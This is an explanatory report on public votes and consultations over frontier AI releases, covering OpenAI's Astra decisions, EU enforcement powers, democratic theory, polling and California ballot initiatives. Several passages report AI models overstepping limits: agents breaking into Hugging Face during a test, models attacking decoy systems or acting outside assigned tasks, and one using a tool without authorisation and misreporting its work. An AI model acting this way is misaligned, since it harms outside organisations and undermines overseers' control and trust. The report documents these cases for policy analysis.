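# Public votes and consultations on frontier AI releases, and the expert testimony behind them

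## Who decides on AI releases now, and how the public can be asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, and a release makes one available outside the company that developed it. So far developers have mostly decided for themselves who may use each new model and on what terms, though some governments can intervene. The public could also have a say through a vote, an official call for comments, or a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

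The precedents for asking the public come from other technologies. Voters and citizens' panels have considered genetic engineering, modified mosquitoes and stem-cell research. They had to rely heavily on expert testimony, meaning claims about facts or the future that carry weight because of the speaker's expertise, and the experts disagreed. How far these precedents apply to AI depends partly on how a release works.

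### The stages of a release

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described three stages a model goes through. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the outside. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access to it. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

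The term "external deployment" covers very different arrangements. Under limited access, the developer chooses the customers. Under general access, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), but the model still runs on computers that the developer controls. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters for download, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and alter it.

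As long as a developer hosts its model, it can ban accounts, check identities, narrow what the model will help with, or shut the model off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, lists most of these measures as possible safeguards. Almost none of them work once the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies. The framework therefore treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment, in which testers should try retraining the model as an attacker might.

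Even a hosted model's release is not fully reversible, because withdrawing the model does not withdraw what people have already made with it, such as a working attack on a piece of software. Harm can also come before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. A public vote on release would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing, with no customer involved.

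### OpenAI's decisions from August to November 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra, given how well the model had done in internal tests. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

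By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this definition. In *Path to Astra* (2026) the company reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and that it now considered the remaining risk low enough to go ahead. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers had access to the strongest hacking functions. A ballot question about "releasing Astra" would therefore have had to specify whether it meant the general access planned for most functions or the limited access to the most dangerous ones.

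Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate decides whether a release goes ahead and accepts any remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

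OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that its model had passed. The April 2025 text of the framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified matching safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The company did stop some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

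Later in September the same company made the opposite decision and called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Saachi Jain, who heads the company's safety systems, said it did so because the model fell short on staying within its permissions and on reporting its work to the user. In one test the model tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. Headlines such as Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) described a cancellation, but OpenAI's own phrase, "held back", is probably more accurate, since the company may train the underlying model further and build later products on it.

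OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, having paused training of its most capable systems until it had cut their internet access, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This time paying users and developers got the model on the same day, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI again rated it Critical in cybersecurity. It is the company's first public model with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, as InfoCity noted in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI had released a model, held one back and released another within 75 days.

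### The European Commission's power over market access

The European Commission, the EU's executive, provides the strongest outside check on such decisions. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

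The Commission has started with its milder powers. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded providers that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had attacked outside organisations. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have restricted any frontier model.

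How early in a model's life the power begins is disputed. Some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official read it more broadly, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies may well contest that in court. Even under the broader reading, the developer decides on ordinary internal use.

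The power also covers only the EU market, so an order would not affect customers elsewhere. A recall makes sense mainly for hosted models. The Commission could order a company to stop distributing a model's weights, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies.

### Facts, forecasts and acceptable risk

When a developer calls a model safe to release, it is making a claim of fact, a forecast and a judgement. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick it into forbidden hacking help, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another laboratory with the same access could check this claim of fact. The developer is forecasting when it estimates how many criminals will get past the refusals and other layers of protection, how much damage they will do, and how much good defenders will do with the same model. Deciding whether the good is worth the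 damage is a judgement of acceptable risk, and security engineers have no more authority on that than anyone else.

OpenAI's procedures keep assessing a risk fairly separate from accepting it. Under the Preparedness Framework, one report covers what the model can do and another covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive decides separately whether to accept that risk. The contents list of the company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise has separate headings for identifying risks, analysing them and determining whether to accept them. This separation is useful for anyone who wants the public to have a say, because another body could in principle decide whether to accept the risk without running any tests itself.

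The separation is less clean in practice, because test results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But Origo reported that Astra did sometimes act outside its assigned task in simulated exercises by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. Both findings can be true, but voters who heard only the first would get a very different picture of Astra from voters who heard only the second.

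Outsiders also have trouble checking. In November OpenAI let in "embedded assessors" from four research organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

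Definitions also contain value judgements, which are easy to miss. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It excludes political persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies. Those may be sensible choices for a company, but a citizen who worries most about election manipulation would find that OpenAI had excluded it from the framework before anyone measured the risk.

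Politicians also mix the different kinds of claim. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her statement bases a verdict on the developer's description alone, with no forecast of what the safeguards would prevent and no weighing of benefits.

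### Ways of asking the public

OpenAI has said more than once that society should make some of these decisions. In September it wrote that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and said society should decide how far that is. They did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

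The established procedures differ in who writes the question and what happens to the answer. The durations below are rough and vary considerably by country.

| Form | Who frames the question | Who answers | Does the result bind? | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular initiative | Citizens, who draft a proposal and collect signatures to force a vote | All eligible voters who take part | Often, within the limits of higher law | One year to several |
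| Referendum called by a legislature | The legislature | All eligible voters who take part | Depends on the constitution or the law that calls the vote | Months to more than a year |
| Advisory vote | Usually a legislature, government or local council | All eligible voters who take part | No; the authorities may lawfully ignore it | Months to more than a year |
| Public consultation | The authority that made the proposal | Anyone who chooses to comment | No; the authority decides | Weeks to months |
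| Citizens' assembly | The body that commissions it | A group drawn by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and recommends | No, unless an authority has undertaken to act on it | Several months, with recruitment |
| Opinion poll | The pollster or its client | A sample of the population | No | Days to weeks |

The rows overlap a little. A legislature can call a referendum and make it advisory, and a result that isn't legally binding may still be hard to defy. Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union was advisory, but Parliament acted on it. The three forms without a mass vote also measure different things. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so a large number of hostile comments is poor evidence of what the population thinks. A good poll is better evidence, but most respondents will have given the question very little thought. Members of a citizens'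 assembly have thought about it for days, but there are few of them.

Governments have already run consultations on AI. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission was taking comments on draft guidelines for it until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The comment period still had more than five weeks left when the ban began, while OpenAI had taken less than four weeks to go from its first public doubts about Astra to the start of the release.

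There has probably never been a public vote on whether to release a particular AI model, though the evidence is thin. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, wrote in 2026 that no referendum was held on deploying these systems. He was making an argument and cited no search of national or local ballot records, so he could have missed an obscure local vote. OpenAI's published accounts of its Astra decisions don't mention a public vote.

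Sidley wants a vote but admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper." Naming a model would not work well. A campaign over GPT-6.1 Astra that began when OpenAI shelved it would have had about seven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it as the subject of debate. A question about a rule would stay relevant for longer. For instance, voters could be asked whether any model above a stated level of capability should need an independent assessment before general access. Californians have already tried to put AI rules on the ballot by initiative. Voters would judge in advance how much risk is acceptable, and whoever applies the rule would assess the facts about each new model.

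## The arguments for and against letting the public decide

People who want a public vote on AI mostly argue that a company should not risk other people's safety without their consent. The main objection is that ordinary voters cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one and would therefore make bad decisions.

### The consent argument

Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, complains that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent", in a remark that Daily Maverick reprinted. The US senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The complaint rests on three premises:

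1. Releasing a frontier model imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without their authorisation.
3. A public vote, or a body that represents the public, can give that authorisation.

The claim that a release puts outsiders at risk is fairly easy to defend. OpenAI itself rated Astra Critical for hacking, and an attacker could use the model against a hospital that has never been OpenAI's customer. The company would answer that the remaining risk is low, and that holding a model back is also risky because defenders lose a tool that could have found flaws before attackers did. Harris goes much further and claims that the heads of the top laboratories see a 20% chance of human extinction. He doesn't name any of them, so the figure is weak evidence. Anyone who fears that kind of danger should want a say over training and internal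 use as well as release.

The demand for authorisation needs qualifying, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Drivers, for example, do not ask pedestrians for permission. If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, one refusal could stop any road or chemical plant. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more usable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, since most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, drivers carry insurance, and the law punishes recklessness. Frontier AI does worse, since a few companies collect most of the profit and no insurer could cover a catastrophe. But good regulation could fix much of that without a vote on each release. New medicines are already handled this way,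 with a legislature setting the standard and a regulator applying it to each drug without a referendum.

A majority vote can authorise a risk, giving permission that binds the people who disagree, but it cannot give their consent. If 60% of voters accept a risk, the other 40% have refused it and face it anyway. Majority rule is usually defended as fair because equal votes treat people as equals when they have to live under one common decision. The consent argument for a public vote is therefore an argument for giving people an equal say.

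A vote in one country or state would not give an equal say to everyone a release could affect. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and California about 0.5%, while a hosted model can reach customers in most countries and a stolen or published one can reach people in all of them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a strict rule of giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. No existing institution could hold such a vote on AI.

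This objection counts more heavily against a yes than against a no. Californians may refuse a risk for themselves, but if they accept it, they accept it for people in Lagos too. A refusal can also hurt foreigners, who lose whatever benefit the model would have brought them. Still, losing a benefit that nobody had promised is usually a weaker complaint than suffering an attack. (Whether one state's refusal could keep the risk out is a separate question, about jurisdiction.)

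A defender of the present arrangement could reply that voters already have a say, since they elect legislatures that are free to regulate AI. But an election settles hundreds of issues at once, and few people vote on the basis of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered US voters in which AI came last among 13 issues that they said they cared about. Winning an election therefore gives a politician little mandate on AI. That is a good reason to put a separate question on the ballot, though the same lack of interest makes it doubtful that voters would study the question.

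### Whether voters would decide well

A single voter in a large electorate has almost no chance of changing the result, and so has little reason to study the subject, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). His argument applies even more strongly to votes on AI releases, where studying the subject means reading about refusal rates and decoy tests.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan bases a moral argument on voter ignorance. He starts with a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the evidence or failing to understand it. He says the defendant has a right not to lose his freedom that way, and that nobody should enforce the verdict. Elections and referendums also force high-stakes outcomes on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan thinks citizens have the same right to a competent decision. He argues that a country may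 give knowledgeable people more say if this produces better decisions.

He discusses several ways to give political knowledge more weight in a vote. People who pass a test could get extra votes. Or everyone could vote, take a short quiz on basic political facts and give details such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and that estimate would decide the result.

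Brennan's starting point is close to that of the consent argument, because a voter who carelessly approves a dangerous model also imposes a risk on neighbours who never agreed to it. His remedy is harder to defend, at least for AI. Somebody has to write the quiz, and the people most likely to pass a technical one include the developers' employees, many of whom own shares in the companies they work for. Knowing how a model works is also a different skill from forecasting what criminals will do with it. The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. For example, a patient doesn't have to follow a doctor's advice about diet, even if the doctor is right.

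Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, disputes the claim that knowledgeable minorities decide better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group tends to reach better decisions than a small group of the most able people, because the most able often think alike and get stuck on the same problems. She draws on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random selection of diverse problem-solvers outperformed a team of the best individual performers. Security engineers assessing an AI release, for example, might all assume that hospitals will install a software fix within a week, while a hospital administrator would know that some scanners go unpatched for months.

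The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the Hong–Page result in 2014, arguing that it follows almost entirely from its assumptions and proves little about real groups. Even if the result holds, it describes people who build on one another's suggestions, which voters in a referendum mostly don't do. Landemore's argument from deliberation therefore supports a citizens' assembly better than a mass vote, and she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have since proposed such an assembly on AI. For mass votes, Landemore relies more on the mathematics of majorities.

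### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, and that one of these is correct by some standard that does not depend on the vote. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability *p*. The votes are also independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability of a correct majority is

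$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum runs over every *k* large enough to win. As the electorate grows, *P* approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below one half.

If three voters are each right 55% of the time, all three are right about 17% of the time and exactly two about 41% of the time, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, over 99.9%. But if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

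So the theorem supports Landemore if the typical voter is right slightly more than half the time, and Brennan if slightly less. Nobody knows which is true for AI. Voters who knew nothing would be right half the time, but shared misinformation can push most of them below that. A shared story can also shape many people's views at once. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, and said "people relate to that".

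The least realistic assumption is that voters judge independently. If all 101 voters follow one expert who is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and having ten million voters would not improve that.

Far fewer followers than that can still make the majority less accurate. Suppose 30 of the 101 voters follow this expert, while the other 71 vote independently and are each right 55% of the time. When the expert is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the 71 are, which happens about three times in a thousand. When the expert is right, only 21 of them need to be, which is nearly certain. The majority is therefore right about 70% of the time, down from 84% without the expert, even though each follower has become more accurate.

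The majority is somewhat more likely to be right when voters follow rival experts instead of a single one. If voters divide equally among three experts who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. But experts have often read the same papers and worked at the same laboratories, so their mistakes will overlap. Voters also rely heavily on cues, such as endorsements, instead of studying a question themselves. A national vote may therefore reflect far fewer independent judgements than the number of voters suggests.

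### Facts for experts, acceptable risk for the public

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and how much danger a given benefit is worth may not have one. A popular compromise is therefore for experts to handle the facts and forecasts and for the public to judge how much risk is acceptable. This addresses much of Brennan's worry, because voters no longer have to evaluate test results.

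The split fails in some important cases. Experts have to decide how much evidence is enough to call something a fact, and the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 independent test runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still misbehave in up to about 1% of runs. That rate may be fine for a system that recommends films but too high for one that can break into power stations and might make thousands of such runs a day. An expert who reports only that the model "passed" has also decided how much risk is tolerable.

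The experts may also disagree about the size of the risk. There are no past superintelligent systems from which to calculate a failure rate, so estimates of the risk of catastrophe rest on models and judgement. If one expert puts the risk at 20% and another calls it negligible, voters have to choose whom to believe before they can decide whether the risk is acceptable. Leaving the estimates to experts was supposed to spare them that choice. Many of the best-informed experts also work for the companies that want to release the models. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

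The compromise works best for harms that are familiar and frequent enough to count, such as fraud, which can be tracked by the share of fraudulent requests that a model refuses. Most people who call for a vote are worried about rare catastrophes, where the compromise works worst.

### Minorities and the pull of the status quo

A well-informed majority can still treat a minority unfairly. Most voters might gain from cheap AI services while the danger falls mainly on patients in hospitals with old software. A ban could also take a tool away from disabled people who depend on it, while barely affecting everyone else. Each vote counts the same no matter how much the voter stands to lose, and children, who will live longest with the result, cannot vote.

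Constitutional rights and courts can protect some of these people if the law recognises the harm as a violation of a right. Requiring a supermajority, say 60%, is a cruder protection. It makes change harder, which favours whoever prefers the current law, possibly the developers.

Voters also tend to favour the status quo. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in experiments published in 1988 that people chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo. In a referendum, voters who feel unsure can vote no and leave the law as it is. This gives whoever words a question about AI a good deal of power. Unsure voters who answer no to "Should the state require a licence before release?" let companies keep releasing models, but if they answer no to "Should the state permit this release?", they block the release.

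Some of this caution is rational. Voters who refuse to release a model's weights can change their minds in two years, but they cannot get the copies back once the weights are published. This is a reason to treat irreversible releases more strictly than reversible ones, whoever makes the decision.

### Polls on superintelligence

Most polls show that Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. Several come from organisations with a position on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, conducted the interviews online and described its methods in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm polled voters again in September 2026, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could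 Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, recruited respondents from opt-in web panels and made them choose between two policies at a time. It explained the method in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and gave the headline results in *The AI Safety Majority*. Quinnipiac, a university in Connecticut, asked about "powerful AI systems" instead of superintelligence. The Korean reporter 최 gives Quinnipiac's sample size in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full set of answers on pace.

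| Pollster and date | US sample | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute with Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64%: not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5%: continue fast, unregulated development |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
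| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban, or no rules | 63% ban; 17% no rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | The pace at which companies should develop powerful AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |

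The AI Policy Institute's results are the most useful for anyone drafting a ballot question. Respondents reject a ban by three to one when the alternative is mandatory standards, but favor it by more than three to one when the alternative is no rules. A referendum usually offers only one such pair, so whoever chooses the pair has considerable influence over the outcome. The 64% in the 2025 survey has a related weakness, because it combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superhuman AI, and the two groups could vote differently on a permanent ban.

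Sanders's bill combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the package, but its single figure for the whole bill doesn't show how many people would support each half alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

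### Why a poll majority might not survive a vote

Small changes in wording can change poll results on AI risk a lot, so a campaign could truthfully quote whichever result suited it. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out human society. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. These findings are probably more consistent than they look, since Quinnipiac's 73% included only 38% who were very concerned.

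A campaign also raises arguments that a short poll question leaves out. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China leading the field. The group calls this a 14% increase, which probably means 14 percentage points, up from 19%. Supporters were still a minority, but the shift is large for a single argument, and a real campaign would repeat it for months. Opponents of a ban would find many voters receptive to it, since 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China.

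Low interest in the subject makes such shifts more likely. Polls of all adults also include people who don't vote. The Los Angeles Times reported that Americans under 30 worry more about AI than those over 60, and older Americans vote at higher rates. Voters are therefore probably a little less worried than the population as a whole.

A clear majority, 58%, oppose companies building superintelligent AI, but a ban could still lose a public vote. It would lose if one in seven of these opponents changed their minds during the campaign and the other 42% voted against the ban.

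## How AI questions have reached voters

Between October and December 2025, California's Attorney General received five proposals for putting AI rules on the state's November 2026 ballot. One came from a children's nonprofit, one from OpenAI and one from the mother of a deceased OpenAI whistleblower. A man with no experience of political campaigns submitted the other two. None of the five appears to have reached the ballot, but voters in several states did decide on election day whether to allow data centres in their communities. A Swiss campaign is still collecting signatures for a national vote on rules that would cover AI companies.

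### California's initiative process

Californians have been able to make laws by popular initiative since 1911, but most attempts fail. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, counted 2,152 proposals up to December 2025. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and voters passed about 35% of those, so roughly one proposal in fifteen became law. A proposal has to go through six steps:

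1. The proponent sends the full text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, and can amend it for about five weeks as long as the subject stays the same.
2. The Legislative Analyst and the Director of Finance estimate the cost to the state, and the Attorney General writes the official title and summary that every petition must carry.
3. The proponent has 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters. Once the campaign has a quarter of the required number, the legislature must hold a public hearing, but it cannot change the text.
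4. County officials check the signatures, usually by examining a random sample.
5. A measure with enough signatures qualifies for the ballot 131 days before the election (25 June in 2026), unless the proponent withdraws it first.
6. The measure becomes law if more people vote yes than no. If two successful measures conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails.

For 2026, the California Secretary of State required 546,651 signatures for an ordinary law, or statute (5% of the votes for governor in 2022), and 874,641 for an amendment to the state constitution (8%). A proposal that combines the two needs the higher number, according to Ballotpedia's *How many signatures are needed for initiatives in California?*

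Even the lower number requires more than 3,000 valid signatures a day for six months, so most campaigns pay people to collect them. Ballotpedia (2025) put the average cost of a Californian initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million. Campaigns also aim well above the minimum, because officials skip the full count only if the total projected from a random sample is more than 110% of the requirement. For a 2026 statute, that meant at least 601,317 projected signatures, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces new measure eligible* (2026). Initiatives can appear only at statewide general elections, held every two years, so a measure that missed the June 2026 cut-off has to wait until November 2028.

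The legislature added the option to withdraw about a decade ago so that sponsors and lawmakers could make deals. A group can gather its signatures and then offer to drop the measure if lawmakers pass an acceptable bill before the deadline. The group saves the cost of a campaign, and the legislature gets a law that it can later amend like any other. In 2018, for example, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a data-privacy initiative on the last possible day, after the legislature had passed a privacy law.

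The rule on conflicting measures matters most when a company and its critics both have a measure on the ballot. By default, the measure with more yes votes overrides only the clauses that clash, but drafters often add a clause that cancels any rival measure entirely. With such a clause, if 7 million people vote yes to a strict measure and 7.1 million vote yes to a weak one, and both get a majority, only the weak one becomes law, although most voters also approved the strict one. A company that fears a strict measure can therefore gain a lot by proposing a weak one on the same subject.

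### The child-safety measures

The fight over chatbots and children began in the legislature. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill backed by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for families. He signed a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla on companion chatbots, programs that can act as a friend or partner. Padilla's law requires companies that offer these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

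James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense, then filed a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, on 22 October 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors*. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* explains that the initiative would have gone further than the vetoed bill by banning some chatbot behaviour outright, sorting children's AI products into four risk tiers, requiring safety audits and allowing minors to sue over harm.

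OpenAI filed its own measure in December, which largely repeated Padilla's law. Under both measures, the one with more yes votes would win, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative*. If OpenAI's had received more, Californians would have kept roughly the rules they already had, even if a majority had also approved the Common Sense measure. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

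The contest never took place because the two sides merged their measures. On 8 January 2026 the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed the joint text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), as an amendment to a measure already under review, so the two sides did not have to start again. The act would have required chatbot providers to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and pay for yearly independent audits, and it would have banned advertising targeted at children. Common Sense dropped two of its original demands, which were to ban student smartphones in schools and to ban minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Steyer said in a Common Sense Media statement that the merger would avoid confusing voters with competing measures.

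Reports disagreed about whether California's proposed law on AI and child safety was a statute or a constitutional amendment. The filed text rewrites a chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels it an "initiative statute", so it needed 546,651 signatures. CalMatters gave that figure but described the measure as a constitutional amendment, which would have needed 874,641.

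Padilla also mistakenly treated the measure as a constitutional amendment when he objected that it would be too hard to update. He still had a point, because the text allowed the legislature to amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes, while most ordinary bills need a simple majority. He also preferred legislative hearings, where the public could comment before the wording was final.

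Other child-safety groups thought the merged measure protected the companies. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported on two of them. More than two dozen organisations later signed a letter asking OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee while lawmakers worked on a bill. According to Decrypt, the signatories objected that the measure defined harm too narrowly and limited both enforcement and families' ability to bring claims.

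The filed text supports much of this. It defines "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, and the yearly risk assessments would have covered only those risks. Separate clauses address emotional dependence and romantic role-play. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. The full audit reports would have stayed confidential. Families could still have sued individually for actual harm under other laws, so the measure did not give companies complete immunity.

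The measure's backers probably gave up between early April and 25 June 2026. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still listed it as cleared for signature gathering on 3 April. The California Secretary of State (2026) announced that nine initiatives qualified on 25 June. The measure was almost certainly not one of them, since the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded after the election that data-centre questions were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot.

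California lawmakers passed Adam's Law, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT coached him. The law requires crisis support inside the app, age verification, parental controls and limits on advertising to children (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation.

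OpenAI, which a year earlier had favoured stopping state-level AI laws, lobbied over the details and then endorsed the result. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks. Anthropic secured an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18.

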